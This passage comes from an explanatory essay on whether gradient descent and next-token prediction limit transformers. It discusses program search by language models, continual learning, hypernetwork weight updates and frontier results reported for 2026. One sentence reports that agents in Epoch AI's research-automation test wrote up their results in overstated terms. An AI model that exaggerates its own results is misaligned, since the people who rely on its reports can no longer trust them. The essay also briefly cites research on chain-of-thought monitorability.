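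*LLM-ERM* (Singhal, Malach and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid both problems by having a language model suggest the programs. The model receives some labelled examples and writes a program that might explain them. Ordinary software runs the program on those examples and on others held back for checking. After a fixed number of attempts, or sooner if a program does well enough, the method keeps the program with the fewest errors on the held-back examples. The model gets no feedback between attempts, and its weights stay fixed.

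With 200 examples, this method usually recovered the exact rule for several kinds of parity, recognising prime numbers, and similar tasks. Many of the programs also worked on inputs of any length. Those for palindromes and nested brackets were accurate but not always exact. Transformers trained with SGD fitted their training data but did no better than chance on new examples of the harder tasks, including a parity of ten hidden bits, even with 100,000 training examples. Fine-tuning a pretrained model didn't help, and neither did showing it the examples and asking for answers directly.

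Language models are trained on a great deal of text about primes and parity, so the search could draw on prior knowledge. In one run on primes, GPT-5 began with rules about final digits and ended with a textbook primality test. But it could not have learned from its training data which ten bits Singhal and colleagues had picked for the parity task. There it tried some simple rules, then treated the examples as linear equations and solved for the ten positions. The language-model search and SGD both failed on a parity computed from SHA-256, a function that cryptographers designed to have no usable pattern.

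This fits poorly with premise 3. Training a network directly on the examples did not find the function, but a network that gradient descent had trained on other things found it.

### Improving a program instead of a network

A coding agent can also keep improving a program after writing it. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) had OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, write programs that play video games and control simulated robots. Codex ran each program, studied logs and replays of its failures, edited the code and tried again, without training a network.

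In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an early version of the program scored 387. It never missed the ball, but the ball settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. Codex found this in the replay and added a rule to shift the aim after a long spell without points, which raised the score to 507. A rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and late-game adjustments brought it to 864, the maximum. The programs for two simulated robots reached scores typical of networks trained by reinforcement learning.

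One edit to a program can replace a whole strategy, unlike a gradient step. But the approach is limited to what people or agents can express as rules. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long exploration, one program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed list of 86 moves, which wouldn't help in a new level. Weng can't imagine an agent writing plain code that recognises the objects in photographs. GPT-6 Astra had the same difficulty when it tried to write weights for recognising handwritten digits.

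One compromise is to write the rules in code and train the rest with gradient descent. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that examines a network's internal state during training to find what the network is failing to learn, then writes a small program and inserts it as a new layer. Gradient descent keeps training the other weights, including those that set how much the network relies on the program.

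The company tested these code layers on CLRS-Text, a collection of problems that textbook algorithms solve. An ordinary transformer did well on problem sizes in its training data but badly on sizes between them, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model it worked on, and its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%.

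These are doubleAI's own early results. The numbers in the first look impressive, but a coding agent has probably read programs for every algorithm in the collection, so some of the gain may come from copying a known answer into the network. The competition result is harder to explain that way, but it is also much smaller. Still, the transformer's failure fits Skalse's complaint that networks are more like circuits than programs, and inserting a program directly addresses that problem.

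### What if the searcher is itself a trained network?

Agents that can improve one network might also invent better designs and training methods for networks in general. The research group Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. Agents then were evidently much better at finding a rule behind some examples than at inventing a new training method.

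Gradient descent produced all of these agents, so it indirectly finds whatever they find, much as evolution indirectly produced the jet engine by producing the people who built it. A proof that gradient descent can't train a network to do some task therefore leaves open whether it can train an agent that writes the network, or a program for the task, by hand. To defend premise 3, a critic has to argue that no trained agent will be good enough at research to make up for what training misses.

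One can still make that argument. If research needs the missing ability, agents can't supply it, and we would expect Epoch AI's result. We would also expect that result if the agents were not good enough yet.

Some automated searches could also inherit the biases of gradient descent. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that generate weights for other networks, some of which learned from large collections of finished models. Since gradient descent trained nearly all of those models, these generators will probably produce similar ones. An agent that judges each new design by training it briefly has the same problem as human researchers who do so. It avoids the problem only when it writes the working parts itself, as doubleAI's agent did with its code layers.

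## Can a model trained to imitate text learn to keep learning?

The weights of the model behind Codex stayed fixed while it improved its Breakout program. A person who spent a week on the same project would learn a little from it. Researchers call this ability to keep improving from experience continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that won't be solved within a few years, and that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed.

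In March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that training a model to imitate can't give it the ability to keep learning. This is a version of premise 3 in which he names the missing ability and gives a reason training doesn't produce it.

### Imitating a learner with fixed weights

Byrnes's examples of real continual learning are the human brain, the game-playing program AlphaZero, and the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari games by trial and error in 2013. Each has a way of choosing its next action and a rule that permanently changes its adjustable parameters to improve later actions. Such learners can start from nothing, discover strategies that nobody showed them, and build on what they have learned.

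Continual learning takes more than storing facts. Suppose someone gave an adult from 30,000 BC a searchable database of a thousand textbooks and asked them to design a cheaper laser scanner. Nearly every entry would use terms like "pulsed laser", which take years of study to understand.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. A deep Q network changes its weights over millions of steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before.
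2. Suppose a transformer trains on a recording of a million of these steps, predicting the learner's next move as it goes from random play to skilled play.
3. After training, the transformer's weights stay fixed.
4. To continue as the learner would have, the transformer has to work out how the learner's weights would have gone on changing. It can use only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs.
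5. The only practical way to find out what millions of steps of a large learning algorithm produce is to run them.

Byrnes concludes that the transformer may play as well as anything in its training data, but that it won't keep improving over the next ten million moves. Solomonoff induction would succeed because it searches over every program, including the learner's own, whereas gradient descent can select only functions that a transformer can compute.

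Byrnes says the claim doesn't imply that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. Byrnes also takes no position on how much today's models still depend on imitation after reinforcement learning, or on whether engineers could write code that collects new data and keeps training a model on it. Byrnes does expect someone to invent a working method of that kind eventually. Since other researchers have shown that transformers can imitate a few weight updates internally, Byrnes allows that future models might reproduce what a person learns in a minute. In the comments, though, Byrnes extends the claim from imitation to reinforcement learning.

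One commenter thought the limit came from the number of layers. A single pass can carry out only about as many successive learning steps as it has layers. If each step takes at least one layer, the 126 blocks of Llama 3.1 405B allow at most 126 steps, however much text the model has read. This would be true whatever method set the weights, so it is an objection to premise 1. A recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle store another network's weights there and update them at every step. Byrnes accepts this, but expects that training would never find such an update rule and that the rule would run many orders of magnitude too slowly. That is premise 3, for which Byrnes offers mostly judgement rather than proof.

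Researchers have tried a small version of the experiment, called algorithm distillation, in which a transformer trains on recordings of a reinforcement learner improving at a task. Byrnes suspects that these transformers learn from the recordings how to play well, not how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video-game boss may then do it in five minutes, but that doesn't show any skill at working out how to beat bosses. A better test would cut the recordings off while the reinforcement learner is still improving and check whether the transformer overtakes it. Byrnes read three papers in the field and found none of them convincing.

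Another commenter trained an LSTM to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that the LSTM kept learning until round 100, past the length of its training examples. But the method only has to track the number of plays and the winnings for each machine, which is much simpler than updating a million weights.

### A textbook for a model that has never seen a matrix

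Byrnes's best-known illustration is a thought experiment in which researchers train a language model on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask hard questions whose answers aren't in the textbooks. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

The concepts in a linear algebra textbook depend on one another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points in the same direction, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix. To follow that sentence, a reader needs to know what vectors and matrices are and how to multiply a matrix by a vector. A student learns these over several weeks, and each one changes the student's brain so that the next chapter makes sense. The model processes the chapter on eigenvectors with the same weights it had on page one.

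Byrnes argues that notes don't help. If the student could send her notes back in time to before the course, her earlier self would still need weeks to understand them. A model with fixed weights is always in that earlier self's position. Byrnes thinks it would do no better with the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing matrices.

Nobody had run this experiment, so Byrnes pointed to indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, models often get lost in unusual private code, and mathematicians said that models had not produced useful new concepts. That was in March 2026, before most of the year's AI results in mathematics, which bear on the mathematicians' claim. The evidence also fits the milder view that models learn less well from a prompt than from training, which hardly anyone disputes.

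### Can notes do the work of new weights?

The longest exchange in the comments was about what a model gains from its own writing. One commenter argued that changing a model's weights and adding to its key-value cache, the results it stores for earlier tokens, differ little in principle because both change how it processes the next token. A model could work out what a matrix is and write a clear explanation, and the stored results at the end of that explanation could represent the concept for later use.

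Byrnes replied that within the network, information never moves from a later layer to an earlier one. Suppose that understanding matrices takes 40 layers, multiplication 40 more, and eigenvectors another 40. At a later token, the model can use the finished idea of a matrix only after that token's 40th layer. Understanding eigenvectors therefore takes 120 layers at any token, so a model with 100 layers can't do it, however many pages come before.

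Writing is a way around this, because each new token goes back in at the first layer. The commenter hoped that a good explanation would let the model reach in five layers a conclusion that had first taken it 40. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that a model's notes are just more of the same kind of text. Byrnes thought no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass.

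The commenter still thought such a text might exist for a future model. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, for trying several, and for noticing when one hasn't helped. The commenter conceded that current models do this badly and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it, but said AI research might not need much of it, because the fields that AI research relies on are already well developed. Another reader sided with Byrnes, saying that an algorithm that compressed years of human learning into about ten steps of concept formation would probably fail in practice.

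A transformer that writes enough tokens can run any program, including a learning algorithm. The most literal way to run one is to write out all the learner's weights after each update. A learner with a million 16-bit weights holds 16 million bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so writing out the weights once takes about a million tokens. Doing that after each of a million updates takes about a trillion tokens.

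People don't write out their synapses either, but a mathematician who has spent a year on a problem can sometimes explain most of what matters in ten pages. So the disagreement is about how much of what a learner gains fits into a text that its earlier self could use quickly. I find Byrnes convincing about skills like playing Breakout, but less so about mathematics, where people have always worked hard to make their discoveries easy to explain.

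It is also hard to say what would refute the claim. One reader argued that the same reasoning might have led people ten years ago to rule out eight-hour programming tasks, since these involve learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. That may be right, but then almost any success could be explained as a mixture of things the model already knew.

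### Models that have never seen zero or a computer

The closest experiments remove a smaller concept than linear algebra from the training data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models on 10,000 short addition and subtraction problems without the number zero, where the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers like 10 and 20. None of the models could then solve problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0, including those that had first trained on ordinary English. Two open models with about a billion parameters also failed after the researchers replaced the digits and signs with new symbols.

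The models learned zero easily once it was in their training data. With 64 examples among the 10,000, the model pretrained on English got more than 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Pretraining on English roughly halved the number of examples needed.

This pattern fits Byrnes's view that new concepts have to go into the weights, but the experiment instead tested whether models could invent zero, which took people many centuries. The prompt didn't explain zero, and the models had to answer at once, without working through any steps first. Nine was also among the hardest numbers to leave out, and fours and fives were easier, so part of the trouble may be that zero is at the end of the range.

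Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did put the new material in the prompt. They trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on English text published before 1931, which contained nothing about digital computers or Python. They then showed the models some short Python programs and asked them to write others, allowing 100 attempts at each problem.

The models solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly with scale but remained far below those of similar models trained on web text.

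This is the sort of shallow success that Byrnes would predict. But the models got only examples, with no textbook, and they are small by current standards. Errors in the scanned text also made their training much less efficient. The filter missed some modern text, since the largest model knew some details of the Second World War. The method also wouldn't work for linear algebra itself, because mathematicians had worked out much of it before 1931.

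Transformers do better when training has prepared them for the kind of novelty they meet. Bau Lab's *In-Context Algebra* describes models trained on puzzles about groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members, like adding hours on a clock. Each puzzle gives the symbols new meanings at random, so the model has to work them out from the facts in the prompt. The models were nearly perfect on new puzzles about familiar types of group, and also generalised to groups that weren't in their training data. This counts against Skalse's doubts about whether networks can reason with variables. But every puzzle was about a group, so training could teach a general method for groups in advance.

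### Learning from a prompt, and from experience

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models on a broader range of tasks. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that the models were unlikely to have been trained on, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a check without the documents, the score was below 1%.

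So models with fixed weights can use some new knowledge from a prompt. The low scores also look worse than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one of its criteria, and the average task has 16.6. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve

0.9^16.6 ≈ 17%

of the tasks, which happens to be the average score. Dou and colleagues also found that many failures came from ignoring something in the document. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 71.6% of the requirements it examined to explicit statements in the task or document, and only 0.4% couldn't be derived from either. It also found that twelve existing methods for helping models use long documents did little better than just supplying the whole text.

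Carelessness with stated rules is a different weakness from the one Byrnes describes. The models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks such as working out a law from experimental data, which is closer to forming a new concept. But the benchmark's easier parts don't refute Byrnes either, because an invented legal system still has familiar features such as courts, contracts and precedents. GPT-5.1 is also now well behind the best models.

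Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests learning from experience instead of from a document. Each system goes through a sequence of related tasks, such as 120 hands of poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, or 19 repairs to the same codebase. Its gain is its score minus the score of the same system when it forgets everything between tasks, scaled so that a gain of 1 would take it from that baseline to a reference ceiling.

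| Model | Gain with the full history in the prompt | Gain with a notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.241 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.036 | 0.081 |

All twelve systems tested had positive average gains, but none got a quarter of the way to the ceiling. For two of these three models, writing notes helped less than keeping the full history, which gives some support to Byrnes's doubts about notes, though GPT-5.4 gained more (0.224) with a separate memory program called Mem0. The sequences are short, and learning that an opponent folds too often is closer to collecting information than to forming new concepts, so the benchmark is weak evidence about whether the gains would continue for years.

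### Changing the weights during use

If fixed weights are the problem, engineers can let the weights change. In test-time training, the model keeps updating its weights by gradient descent on the text it reads. With one update every 1,000 tokens, a million tokens give 1,000 updates, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. The number of learning steps then grows with the length of the text and is no longer limited by the number of layers. Some versions train the model beforehand so that these updates work well.

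The traditional worry about continual learning was catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task ruins a network's performance on earlier ones. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale has greatly reduced this problem. Larger and pretrained networks forget less, partly because updates for different tasks interfere less with one another in wider networks. Companies already train a model on ordinary text, then on instructions, then by reinforcement learning, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. According to the essay, current models are weakest at cumulative learning, where each new idea makes the next one easier to learn. Byrnes's linear algebra student also needs this kind of learning.

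Training on a single document takes time, and a model that trains only on a document's exact words may not learn to answer questions about it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document once and directly produce a weight update for a language model. The update is a LoRA, which changes a large table of weights by adding the product of two thin ones:

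new W = W + α × B × A

For a table of 2,000 by 2,000, a rank-8 update needs only 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The hypernetwork learned from millions of documents with questions about them. Its loss was

KL divergence between (the original model's answers with the document in the prompt) and (the updated model's answers without it)

The method took less than a second per document, compared with more than 100 seconds for ordinary training towards the same target. On short passages from SQuAD, a reading test, the updated model without the passage achieved 82.5% of the original model's score with it. On three tests with longer documents, this figure was about 86%, 54% and 48%. As a side effect, when the researchers replaced the passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the updated model scored only 0.096, while the original model with that sentence in its prompt scored 0.201.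 They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the stored text, and that adding unrelated questions to its training would help.

A reader raised this work as an objection to Byrnes, who didn't think it counted as real continual learning. There is good reason to agree with him, because the loss trains the updated model to behave like a model with the document in its prompt. If a model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its prompt, training the updated model to copy its answers won't teach it to understand the textbook.

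Repeated updates might get further, since a model that had learned the chapter on matrices could then read the chapter on eigenvectors with changed weights. The results contain weak evidence of this. On two of the long-document tests, the updated model did slightly better than the original when both could read the text. But the researchers think it was relying on stored facts when the answer was cut off or hard to find, which isn't the same as understanding more.

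Later work is moving towards repeated updates. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to let an agent repeatedly update its weights from a supervisor's spoken or written feedback. Separate updates for a stream of documents soon pile up, so *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines the hypernetwork's internal results for several documents and then turns them into a single update of fixed size. This worked better than merging the finished updates. Neither paper shows a model building up a new field one concept at a time.

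### Where the learning rule comes from

These methods differ in whether the weights change, and in whether engineers wrote the rule for learning or training found it:

| | Weights stay fixed | Weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Training found the rule | Learning from the prompt | Doc-to-LoRA, vSFT |
| Engineers wrote the rule | Software that stores and retrieves past sessions | Test-time training, deep Q network |

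Byrnes's argument is about learning from the prompt. Doc-to-LoRA shows that gradient descent can also find a rule for changing weights, although engineers had to build the hypernetwork and connect it to the model. Next-token training alone would not have produced it. If Byrnes is right, the limit applies to what a model learns by imitation, and gradient descent could still supply the missing ability through an engineered training loop.

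Another, simpler explanation for why models are poor at learning from a prompt is that most of the long texts they train on are finished books and articles, which seldom show somebody failing, getting feedback and improving. If so, a model trained on long records of people and programs learning should get much better at learning from a prompt, as Millidge's advice to change the data would suggest. Byrnes would expect such a model to manage a few more steps of learning and then level off.

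## What do the strongest models of 2026 show about these limits?

It will take years to check Byrnes's prediction that models with fixed weights stop improving. In 2023 and 2024, researchers made several other claims about the limits of transformers, and many of these have already been tested on newer models.

### Multiplying three-digit numbers

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on three kinds of problem that take many small steps: long multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two neighbours. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems of all three kinds.

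Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on more complex ones. Adding worked steps to the training data didn't change this. They also spent about $90,000 on training for much longer in the hope of grokking, but that didn't change it either. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of learning the procedure. On four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

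The paper acknowledges that transformers can express all three tasks, so its claim is a version of premise 3. Its reason to expect the failures to last resembles LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, but allows for recovery. Suppose a model goes wrong at each step with probability ε, and once wrong, gets back on track with probability at most c. Over a long calculation,

chance of ending up wrong ≥ ε / (ε + c)

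Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is tiny, because a wrong intermediate result leads to the right answer only by luck. Under that assumption, the model almost always fails. But a model that checks its work can have a much larger c. If ε is 0.01 and c is 0.1, the formula only guarantees a failure rate of at least 9%.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 newer models on four-digit by four-digit multiplication. They also tested them on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt included ten solved examples, and the models had to answer without writing any steps. These are some of the results:

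| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |

The researchers couldn't control how each provider ran its model, so small differences in scores mean little, but GPT-5.5 is far better at multiplying four-digit numbers without any working than GPT-4 was at multiplying three-digit ones. Models that can use a calculator or write code don't need to learn multiplication.

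Large language models can multiply, but they may still do it by matching fragments of problems they saw in training. There are only 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a company could generate a large share of them as training data. Dziri and colleagues would expect a model to do well on problem sizes it had practised.

The improvement probably doesn't come mainly from extra layers. *GPT-6 Astra Explained in 10,000 Characters* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, reports OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the leading models' depth of computation is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, a network at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can have weights that multiply four-digit numbers in one pass. In 2023, premise 3 would have looked true of multiplication, but later training found such weights, so premise 4 was false. Later models may also be wider and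 trained on better data, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

### Which digits do small models get wrong?

Small models still multiply badly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five open models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters nearly 17,000 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The models had to answer immediately, and their overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. Google's Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of two-digit by two-digit problems but only 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit problems.

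Take 412 × 683 = 281,396. The last digit depends only on 2 × 3, and rounding to 400 × 700 gives the first two digits. But the hundreds digit depends on all six input digits:

4 × 3 + 1 × 8 + 2 × 6 + 1 carried = 33, so write 3 and carry 3

Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would first learn the easy digits at both ends of the answer, and found that they did. Wrong answers still tend to be close, and those from Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1% on average. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in those from Google and Meta.

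Size alone doesn't explain these failures, because Qwen3.5-0.8B scored higher than Qwen3.5-2B (60.8% against 56.4%). Training data seems to matter a lot. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on multiplication with the working shown in every example, the models quickly learned to write it out and get the right answer. When few examples showed the working, accuracy stayed near zero throughout next-token training. Ordinary text contains many products without the working, so a model trained mostly on such text gets little help with the middle digits.

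### Learning to combine known steps

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, studied whether a model that has learned all the steps of a procedure can easily learn to put them together. One of their tasks uses a list of paired words. Here is a simplified version:

ab3cd **P** · ef1gh **Q** · cd7ef **R**

The model starts at ab3cd, which ends in "cd", so it finds the word that begins with "cd", cd7ef, and writes that word's partner, R. Since cd7ef ends in "ef", the next word is ef1gh, whose partner is Q. The answer is "R Q". Because the model writes only the partners, it has to look left from R to find cd7ef, find the word that begins with "ef", and look right for the next partner.

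The researchers trained a 150-million-parameter transformer on this combined task and on simpler tasks that used the same steps, such as copying a list backwards. It learned the simpler tasks but needed about a million examples of the combined one, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks together. Training without the simpler tasks made little difference. A small search program that was given the steps ready-made learned the combined task from a single example.

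Easier examples did help the transformers that Wang, Nichani and colleagues trained on chains of lookups, perhaps because those examples were shorter versions of the same task. Thomm and colleagues, by contrast, marked each simpler task with its own label, so their model could learn each one without ever combining them. Better training signals also reduced the data needed. When the researchers gave a 28-million-parameter model extra targets in its middle layers, it learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the larger model got nothing right with that many.

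Thomm and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4, which got every problem wrong, even with a description and worked examples in the prompt. It sometimes succeeded when it could write and run code, but it never tested its program on the solved example it was given. On a second task, which also involved counting, it reached 42% after the researchers showed it a detailed procedure.

These failures were already starting to disappear when the paper came out. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in writing, got 70% right on the paired-word task when given a description and using step-by-step reasoning. Current agents write and debug much longer programs.

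The paper's claim about how much data is needed has held up better. Newer models train on far more data, so their success doesn't show that they learn combinations efficiently. A million examples of the paired-word task contain about six times as many tokens as the number of words a typical 13-year-old has heard.

### Seven operations in a row

Nested arithmetic is one of the simplest things that many large models still do badly without written steps. For example:

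((((7 − 3) × 5) + 4) ÷ 6) × 9 = 36

Qwen3.5-397B is nearly perfect at multiplication but gets fewer than one in five nested problems right. This may be because a network can work out many of the digit products in multiplication at the same time, but has to do nested operations in order, since each one needs the result of the one before it.

A lack of layers is an unlikely explanation. Qwen3-235B, an earlier model from the same company, has 94 layers, about 13 for each of seven operations, yet it scored 11%. GPT-5.5's near-perfect score shows that gradient descent can train a network to do this task.

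A more likely problem is that an ordinary transformer can't reuse its layers within one pass, so training has to build a separate copy of a skill like multiplication at each depth where it is needed. Ordinary text does little to train these copies, because people seldom write a long nested sum followed immediately by the answer. A looped network could use the same layers for every operation. But nobody has tested this explanation on these models, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-5.5 to show how it avoids the problem.

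Some models can also do more than a direct test suggests. Baherwani and colleagues had them count from 1 to 100 before answering. The numbers are the same for every problem, so they carry no information about the answer, but counting raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on nested arithmetic from 61.7% to 91.7%. Counting gives the network more positions to calculate in without adding any layers. Opus could therefore already solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong, without any change to its weights.

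The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because Opus had to write the numbers itself and might have done so more often on certain problems. It may also have causes other than extra calculation, since in a multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, the extra tokens helped even when the network couldn't use the question while processing them.

### Records in mathematics and long tasks

The strongest systems now succeed at much harder tasks. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

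METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts this at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for current public models. The tasks are mostly software work, and the longest figures come from newer tasks with checkable answers.

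Puzzle scores can change even faster. Raschka (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic and generalisation, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9%. Astra's lead on a broad set of programming tasks was much smaller, so a large gain on one test needn't mean an equal gain in general ability.

AI systems have also solved long-open problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that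 work.

Systems trained by gradient descent have also improved on the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that Nye and Saxe couldn't get gradient descent to find directly from random weights, even for 32 inputs. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer than the fast Fourier transform's n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The next month, OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform can be computed in about n√(log n) operations, but no fewer, in the standard model of such calculations, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026). For a million inputs, that is about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million, ignoring constant factors that could cancel the saving in practice.

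One success refutes a claim that these systems can't do a task. Anyone who said in 2024 that systems built on language models would never solve research-level mathematics was wrong. But companies choose which solved problems to announce, so the announced proofs are weak evidence of how often the systems fail. FrontierMath is better evidence of how often they fail because it has a fixed set of problems.

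### How much of this comes from next-token prediction?

The systems behind these results also use reinforcement learning, long chains of thought, tools and sometimes thousands of agents. Their success therefore doesn't show that next-token prediction alone would have been enough.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence comes mostly from training a next-token predictor, and that other methods mostly "harness" it. To support this, OpenAI published its models' next-token losses on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures are in nats per token, the second model gives a typical 1,000-token passage about 10⁶⁵ times the probability that GPT-4 does.

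*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to the same data. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that next-token training is still improving. It isn't clear from these figures whether the recent gains came from more computing power, better data or a new design, and they cover only one company's code.

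Comparing models with the same next-token loss gives a rough idea of how much the other methods add. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open reasoning models with equal loss still improve about half as fast as the best open models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). On that estimate, about half of recent progress in open models came without better next-token prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that this also holds for the closed models that lead the field.

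Testing models without a written chain of thought is another way to separate the causes. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when the underlying next-token model has a lower loss, and that some changes to the architecture also help. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that this ability correlates strongly with loss. This is the best evidence that learning to predict text also builds some ability to reason, although models with lower losses often differ in other ways too.

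Models can still do only a modest amount of reasoning without writing out steps. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested this in 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, about half as fast as in an earlier study that allowed written steps. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Their three-minute figure may be too low, because reasoning models don't usually answer immediately, but it would have to be several hundred times higher to match METR's 27 hours.

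These results don't refute premise 3 if it means that next-token prediction alone won't produce a system that can do long research tasks, and the gap between minutes and hours gives that claim some support. To defend the premise as a claim about everything companies now do to train and run a model, a critic needs to point to an ability that these systems still lack.

### What would a better network cost?

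Even a perfect score can't show how good an undiscovered network would be. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes proof took about 100 years of agent time. A network with better weights or a different design might have found the proof in a few hours, or the problem might take enormous work for any system.

Thomm and colleagues could measure how wasteful ordinary training was on the paired-word task because they had their search program to compare it with. Nobody has a comparable program for research mathematics, so nobody knows how far today's models are from the best possible ones.
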